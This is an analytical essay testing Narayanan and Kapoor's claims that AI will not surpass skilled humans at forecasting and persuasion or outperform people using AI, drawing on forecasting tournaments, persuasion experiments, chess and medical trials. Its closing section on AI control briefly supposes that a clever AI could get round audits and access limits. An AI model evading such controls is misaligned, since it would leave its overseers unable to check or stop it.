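A Cup win and a tie in FutureEval are compatible because luck plays a larger part in the Cup, which ranks individuals on about fifty questions. If ten bots and ten people were all equally skilled, a bot would win half the time, and bots would take at least three of the first five places half the time. FutureEval averages out much of that luck by combining ten forecasters on each side and asking more questions. Its human forecasters are also all professionals, whereas anyone can enter the Cup.

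FutureEval is therefore the better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since it compares AI with a trained team. It is still imperfect, because many of its questions aren't geopolitical. Typical ones were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. The prediction has held so far, but the gap between the bots and the Pros shrank from 20 points to about one in less than a year.

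### Whether the people had AI too

The prediction allows people to use simple automated tools, such as software that averages a team's forecasts. A language model that reads hundreds of pages and suggests a probability is hardly a simple tool. According to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. It isn't clear how many of the Pros did so in FutureEval, or how much it helped them.

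If most of the human forecasters used AI, the tie is between AI systems and people with AI. The same people would probably do worse with only a search engine, so the recent results may understate how far AI has come. ForecastBench has less of this problem, because its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, when language models were much weaker.

Good Judgment says in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that it has always wanted superforecasters and AI to work together. A contest between bots and people can test that proposal only if the organisers record what AI the people used and compare them with a group who had none.

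### Conditional and long-range questions

Most questions in forecasting contests are about whether an event will happen within a few months. Politicians and businesses often need other kinds of forecast, such as what a policy would do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes several kinds of question on which nobody knows how well AI performs.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, for example a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI had improved since but was still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a benchmark to test this. Conditional questions are slow to score because they count only if the condition comes true. If each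 condition has a 10% chance, a researcher needs about 3,400 questions to get the 340 that would reveal a small advantage.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the question someone cares about. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a Democratic victory could predict a bad economy without causing it. Nobody can rerun the election to check. The institute has been using Freeciv, a free strategy game, because researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. AI might separate causes from correlations in a game and still fail in a real economy, where the rules are unknown.

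Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. In July, Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and answered 7%. Preseen's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody will know until 2040. One study has scored 25-year forecasts, but only forecasts made by people.

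The example does show a large difference in cost, since a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. If AI's answers are about as good, it already beats humans easily on questions like this at equal cost. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction seems to be about accuracy, regardless of cost.

AI progress has been hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar mathematics problems that year, and OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little. But Alexander points to a run of such misses, all underestimating AI. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which may work badly when the past is a poor guide. Human and AI forecasters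 share this method, so comparing them with each other wouldn't expose its faults.

### Donations and debate champions

Persuasion also has a kind of limit, since some people won't change their minds whatever anyone says. Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction implies that skilled humans are already close to that limit when they try to persuade people to act against their own interests.

In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If other researchers confirm a gap that large, the canvassers must have been far below the limit for donations.

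The debate result doesn't test the prediction as worded, because people usually lose nothing by changing their opinion in a conversation. The donation result comes closer, since the donor ends up with less money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed similar experiments, in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often donate voluntarily. Someone who gives to a hospital may be glad she did, and the AI may have reminded her of something she already cared about, which is easier than talking her into something she would regret.

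The finding is consistent with the literal prediction, but it weakens the more general idea behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor picked persuasion because they thought people were near the limit there, but people apparently weren't near it in one commercially important form of persuasion. Showing that persuasion against self-interest is different would now take a separate argument. Fraudsters sometimes talk victims out of their savings, so such persuasion is possible, but people may guard their own interests too well for any persuader to get far.

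A better test could give each participant £20 and have either an AI system or an experienced salesperson try to talk them into swapping it for an envelope containing £5. Both kinds of persuader would use the same means of communication and have the same amount of time. The sums would have to be small for ethical reasons, so even a clear AI win wouldn't show that AI could talk someone into giving up a house. Reeves dismisses forecasting as a test but tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful one. In July, he doubted that AI was already superhuman at it.

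### What the next results should look like

A tie between bots and professionals could mean that both have reached the limit, or that one is just overtaking the other. Results over the next year or two should help distinguish these cases.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bot team's score should stay close to zero as models improve, and fresh forecasts by superforecasters should keep pace with the best systems on ForecastBench. If the AI Futures Project is right that the human level isn't a limit, bots could well move clearly ahead of the Pros and keep improving. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that ordinary models with a standard prompt would pass its Pros by mid-2027. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a well-designed forecasting system improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model.

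Alexander's figures imply an earlier date. In July he put the best systems at about 31 points on Metaculus' scale and the top professionals at 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate AI would draw level in under six months and be about 11 points ahead a year after that. But this assumes that the gains continue at the same pace, and a limit would slow them. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

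Bots may still have some room to improve. The makers of winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others, which fits the idea that more information reduces error. Developers can also give a bot only the news from before a past event, see what it predicts and adjust its instructions. People can't practise this way because they already know how major past events, such as the last election, turned out.

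Reeves thinks bots will take a small lead and keep it, while AI moves much further ahead in mathematics and programming. That would be the hardest outcome to recognise. With as much variation between questions as in spring 2026, it would take about 330 shared questions to distinguish a two-point lead from luck, which is more than three tournaments of that size. People could also still dispute the prediction, since one side could call two points meaningful and the other trivial.

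Narayanan and Kapoor have publicly debated members of the AI Futures Project, but they don't appear to have responded to the 2026 results on forecasting or persuasion. They have nothing to retract on forecasting yet. They could make their forecasting prediction much easier to test by saying how many points would count as a meaningful lead, and doing so would be more convincing before the bots get ahead.

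## When the person's tool is the AI itself

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting comes from a broader view of human ability. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own". A chemist who learns to use a calculator, then a database and then an AI adds each tool's abilities to her own. On this view, a better AI makes her more capable too, so it can't surpass her while she is using it.

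This could be either a definition or a prediction. As a definition, it credits people with whatever they get an AI to do. If a chemist types a request in ten seconds and an AI works on it alone for a year, the result counts as hers. No experiment could then show that AI had overtaken people who use AI, because every improvement in the AI would count for both sides. The definition is also arbitrary. An AI agent can use tools and ask people questions, so we could just as well describe the pair as an AI that uses a chemist.

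The assistance claim is a prediction that a person with an AI can do at least as well as the AI alone, which experiments can test. The answer matters a lot for AI control, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue will be much easier if AI isn't meaningfully more capable than people working with it.

They make an exception for chess, where they say the human in a team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". Controlling a nuclear reactor also takes superhuman speed, but they expect engineers to build narrow automated tools for the fast parts while people stay in charge of the whole system.

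### When overriding an AI helps

Anyone can match an AI by handing in its answers unchanged. To beat it, they have to change some of the answers, and they risk doing worse.

Overriding an AI's answers improves the results only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person reviews its answers and overrides 12. She corrects three errors, replaces eight correct answers with wrong ones, and replaces one wrong answer with another. The pair gets 90 + 3 − 8 = 85 cases right, five fewer than the AI alone.

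Her judgment in this example isn't bad. She repaired 3 of the AI's 10 errors (30%) and spoiled 8 of its 90 correct answers (about 9%), so she was more than three times as likely to change a wrong answer for the better as to ruin a right one. She still lowered the score because there were nine times as many right answers to ruin. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the person repairs a share r of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers, the pair's accuracy is

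a + (1 − a)·r − a·s.

This is higher than a only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). The table shows this threshold at different levels of AI accuracy, and how the same person would affect each AI.

| AI alone | How many times likelier she must be to repair an error than to spoil a correct answer | Pair, if she repairs 30% and spoils 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 75% | 3 | 76% |
| 90% | 9 | 85% |
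| 99% | 99 | 90% |

With the same skill, she improves the results of an AI that is right less than about 77% of the time and worsens those of a more accurate one. The table assumes her rates stay the same. In practice, she might learn to override a more accurate AI less often, but its remaining errors would probably be harder to spot.

The AI can help by showing when it is likely to be wrong, so a person may add more to one AI than to another that is equally accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this as the chance that an AI would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An increase of ten percentage points in that chance was associated with a gain of about two points in the pair's accuracy, relative to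 the better of the person and the AI alone.

### Chess teams from 1998

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, the world's top-rated chess player, played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. The computers seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage, perhaps because Topalov could use his to avoid tactical mistakes that Kasparov would have punished.

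In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed teams with any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited their method of working. They were good at getting the machines to analyze the right positions more deeply, and at deciding which machine to trust when their evaluations differed. So at that time even people who played far worse than the machines could still meet the condition for overriding them.

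Accounts differ on when the human stopped helping, but most put it between about 2013 and the end of that decade. By then, chess programs, usually called engines, were far ahead of every human player.

Chess players measure such gaps with Elo ratings. If one side's rating is D points lower than the other's, the share of the points it can expect is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a gap of 100 points, the weaker side gets 36%. With a gap of 700 points, which is roughly how far the best engines are ahead of the best people, it gets 1.7%. In a hundred games, that might mean three draws and no wins. The 700 is approximate because engines mostly play one another, so their ratings and people's come from different pools.

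When a grandmaster disagrees with an engine rated 700 Elo points higher, she is usually wrong. Elo ratings measure the player and the engine separately, though, and a weaker player could in theory still help by noticing the engine's rare mistakes. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, almost every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. If some players still improve on their engines' play, it rarely changes the result, partly because perfect play from both sides probably leads to a draw.

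Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, speed, is incomplete. When AlphaZero beat the leading engine Stockfish in 2017, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Both are far faster than any person, but AlphaZero was nearly a thousand times slower than Stockfish and won because it judged positions better. Deferring to a machine can therefore be the best policy even when speed matters little, if the machine's judgment is better than the person's. The GPQA non-experts had plenty of time, and most of them would have scored higher by copying a 2026 model's answers.

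### Hundreds of experiments

Chess might be unusual, so evidence from many tasks is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper converted every difference to Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If g is 0.5, the average score in the better group beats about 69% of the scores in the other.

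The human-AI pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better member working alone (g = −0.23). Pairs outperformed both members when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Both patterns appear in one experiment in the collection, which used the same design and equally accurate AIs for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. For every hundred answers in the bird task, people must have corrected 17 more of the AI's answers than they made wrong, while in the hotel task they made four more wrong than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

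The average loss may not hold in general. Using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline slightly inflates that baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall gain or loss. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision on every case, which is only one way to work with an AI. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a small gain (g = 0.19) that could be due to chance.

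Most of those AIs were also simple by today's standards. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Pairs did better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though those studies may have differed in other ways too.

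The new analysis is a preprint, and its authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught. Most of the research it covers also can't show whether a person improves on the AI's own performance, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone. The rest can show only whether AI helps people.

### Doctors with a language model

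Several medical trials did include all three conditions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Half had their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, so they were humans with search. The other half also had GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders didn't know who had written which answer.

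The median score was 74% for doctors with their usual resources and 76% for doctors who also had GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but that score comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, and its lead over the doctors without it could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points. When working alone, GPT-4 also used instructions that the researchers had refined in advance. Of the 25 doctors who could use GPT-4, 14 had never used a language model regularly.

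In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better procedure would help. Seventy doctors pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 that gave its own view, compared it with the doctor's and pointed out disagreements. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, up from 75%. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from either group.

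The procedure clearly helped the doctors. Among those who answered before consulting the AI, marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. But there was no sign that the doctors outperformed the AI. On the same marks, the group that started from the AI's view scored 8.9 points higher than the group that started from its own.

A person can also make the AI's answers worse. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. If a doctor includes a mistaken diagnosis in her question, the AI may repeat it as a second opinion.

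A more recent trial used GPT-5 and harder cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, for up to three possible diagnoses per case. Doctors without AI listed the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

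The doctors with AI first answered by themselves, so we can see how they used its suggestions. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers that were right at the start, one became wrong after a bad suggestion. Trusting GPT-5 too little therefore led to far more wrong answers than trusting it too much.

Their own first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Perhaps they tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Comparing their final answers with the other group's is therefore a fairer measure of what the AI added than comparing them with their own first answers. The group without AI had no search engine either, so the trial doesn't show how well a human with search would do.

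In all three trials the AI alone scored highest, although in Everett's the lead could be due to chance. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial of treatment decisions with 92 doctors and five cases in which information arrived in stages. Doctors with the chatbot matched the chatbot alone, and both beat doctors with only search and reference works, according to Cohen in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Jonathan Chen, a senior author of the study, said it challenged him to think more critically about what he had been telling people for years, that a human plus a computer would do better than either alone.

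### Too little trust and too much

Radiologists have the same difficulty. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists. By one measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but its help didn't make them more accurate on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

The opposite mistake happens too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. In another, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

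These mistakes affect the assistance claim differently. Trusting the AI too much can make a person do worse than she would alone, but it can't make the pair do worse than the AI, since someone who always agrees with the AI gets the same score. If the pair does worse than the AI would alone, either the person overrode correct answers or she gave the AI a worse question. More warnings against blind trust could therefore widen the gap between the pair and the AI in a trial like the one on kidney disease.

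Rajpurkar proposes dividing the cases instead, with the AI reading those it is confident about and doctors reading the rest. Suppose an AI is confident about 80 of 100 scans and gets 78 of them right, but gets only 12 of the other 20 right. If a radiologist gets 15 of those 20 right, the pair scores 93, compared with 90 for the AI alone. She could be much worse than the AI overall and still help, as long as she is better at the cases it is unsure about. But if the AI improves until it gets 16 of those 20 right, she lowers the score again.

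It is less clear how much any of this matters to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, whose clinicians worked with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the model's effect was somewhat favourable but not significant. When only about one patient in fifty has a bad outcome, a trial may not detect the benefit of even much better diagnosis. The trial didn't test an AI working alone, which would have been hard to justify.

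A study in *Science* in April 2026 had the opposite gap, because in the emergency cases it compared doctors with AI but didn't test the two together. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that OpenAI's o1 model correctly diagnosed 67% of 76 patients from the information available on arrival, while doctors managed 50% to 55%. The model had only text, and as KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) notes, real doctors also use what they see and hear. A doctor who tells an AI that the patient looks grey and is holding his left arm adds information it couldn't get for itself, although a camera might provide it one day.

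### Novices in a laboratory and agents at OpenAI

AI help sometimes adds little beyond what a search engine provides. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a set of biology laboratory tasks, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Few participants completed the whole set, 5.2% of those with a model and 6.6% of those without, and the models gave no significant gain.

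So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested work done by hand, where a model can explain a technique but the novice still has to carry it out. A language model alone would have scored zero. The trial is evidence that a human with AI may do no better than a human with search when the difficulty lies in something neither tool supplies.

AI working alone also falls short on long tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Without that help, some of them would presumably have failed. So for work of this length, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right for now that people with AI outperform AI alone.

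We can't tell from the figure what the people contributed. A person can intervene by approving a purchase, answering a question about what she wanted or finding a subtle error in the agent's reasoning, but only in the last case has she clearly outthought the agent. Sumner's work on the Bun port included clarifying what he wanted and correcting the agents' mistakes.

### The extended mind and the removal test

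In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that something outside the head can be part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking if it were done inside the head. In their example, two people want to visit a museum. Otto looks up the address in his notebook, and Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say that both believed the museum was at that address even before they looked it up or recalled it, and that Otto's belief was in his notebook.

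Clark and Chalmers thought only some useful objects count as part of a person's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking. He had also accepted the address as correct when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary.

An AI on a chemist's phone may meet the first two conditions, but trust raises a problem for the assistance claim. If she accepts the AI's answers automatically, as Otto accepts his notebook's, there is a better case that the AI is part of her mind, but the rest of her adds nothing to the answers. If she examines each answer and rejects some, she may be adding something, but she is treating the AI more like a colleague. And when the question is new, the AI does the reasoning rather than storing her memory, since she never wrote down or accepted the answer before the AI produced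 it.

Even if we count the AI as part of her, we can still ask which part solved the problem, just as we might ask whether someone solved a problem by eye or by arithmetic. One way to find out is to remove each part in turn and see how the score changes. The table makes this comparison for the experiments that report scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Change if the AI is removed | Change if the person is removed |
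|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −14 | +4 |
| Bird identification | 81% | 73% | 90% | −9 | −17 |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% | −2 | +16 |
| Diagnosis with AI first, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 85% | −10 | +2 |
| Kidney disease, Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | −20.3 | +19.6 |

Both members contributed only in the bird task. In the others, the pair's advantage over the person came from the AI, and the person added nothing measurable or made the result worse. The −2 and the +2 could both be due to chance. If GPT-4 was part of the extended minds of the doctors in the third row, then one part of those minds scored 92% while the whole scored 76%. It is hard to see how that could support the claim that the AI is not ahead in any useful sense of intelligence.

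The test can't always divide the credit. If a safe needs two keys, removing either one leaves it shut, so each key seems to deserve all the credit. The test also covers only the task the experimenters set. In every row a person chose the question, wrote it out and decided what would count as a good answer, and those contributions remained even when the person was removed.

### Setting goals

Defenders of the assistance claim can reply that this is where people matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be overseeing AI and telling it what to do. They note that anyone who has hired outsiders to write software knows how much of the effort goes into specifying what you want. On this view, an experiment with a ready-made question leaves out the part of the job that people do.

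But "setting the goal" covers several things. Deciding what the goal will be is often a matter of authority. A patient decides whether to have an operation, and the surgeon may not overrule her, however much more he knows. Having that authority doesn't make her more skilled at surgery. Even if AIs could do every task better than we can, we might still have the right to decide which tasks they did, and very good reasons to keep that right.

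People also know things about their own wishes that nobody else does. If I want a quiet holiday, a travel agent can't find that out by being clever, and has to ask me. This knowledge is valuable, but having it is more like holding a document nobody else can open than like reasoning well. A search engine that held the only copy of a paper would have the same kind of advantage over a chemist.

Turning a vague wish into a good specification takes intelligence. "Make the website faster" could mean faster for new visitors or for regular ones, and someone has to notice that the two might conflict. Choosing a research problem that is hard enough to matter but still solvable also takes judgment. People may well be better than AI at much of this today, and the interventions at OpenAI may partly reflect that. But an AI can also do this work by asking questions and proposing alternatives, so any human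 advantage could disappear, as it did in chess.

The removal test also works for specifications. Researchers could give the same vague request to an experienced project manager, to an AI, and to the two together, and have each question the customer for an hour. Separate teams would build whatever each specification described, and the customer would judge the results without knowing whose specification each came from. If the manager's specifications led to better products than the AI's, that would be much stronger evidence for the assistance claim than the fact that a person gave the order. None of the trials above tested this.

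The person's authority creates another problem if she is also supposed to keep the AI in check. A doctor who always defers to the AI will match its score but pass on all its mistakes, so nobody is checking it. If she starts overriding it, she acts as a check but may lower the score. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem when they say that having a person approve every decision usually either turns her into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor that skips the approval.

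Narayanan and Kapoor prefer other kinds of control, such as audits, limits on what a system can access and automatic stops when something goes wrong. None of these requires the person in charge to be as good as the AI at its work. Banks limit how much a trader can risk without needing a risk manager who trades better than he does. A clever enough AI could get round such controls, but if they hold, people could keep control of systems that perform better without human help. Their case for control therefore depends less on their claim about intelligence than they suggest.
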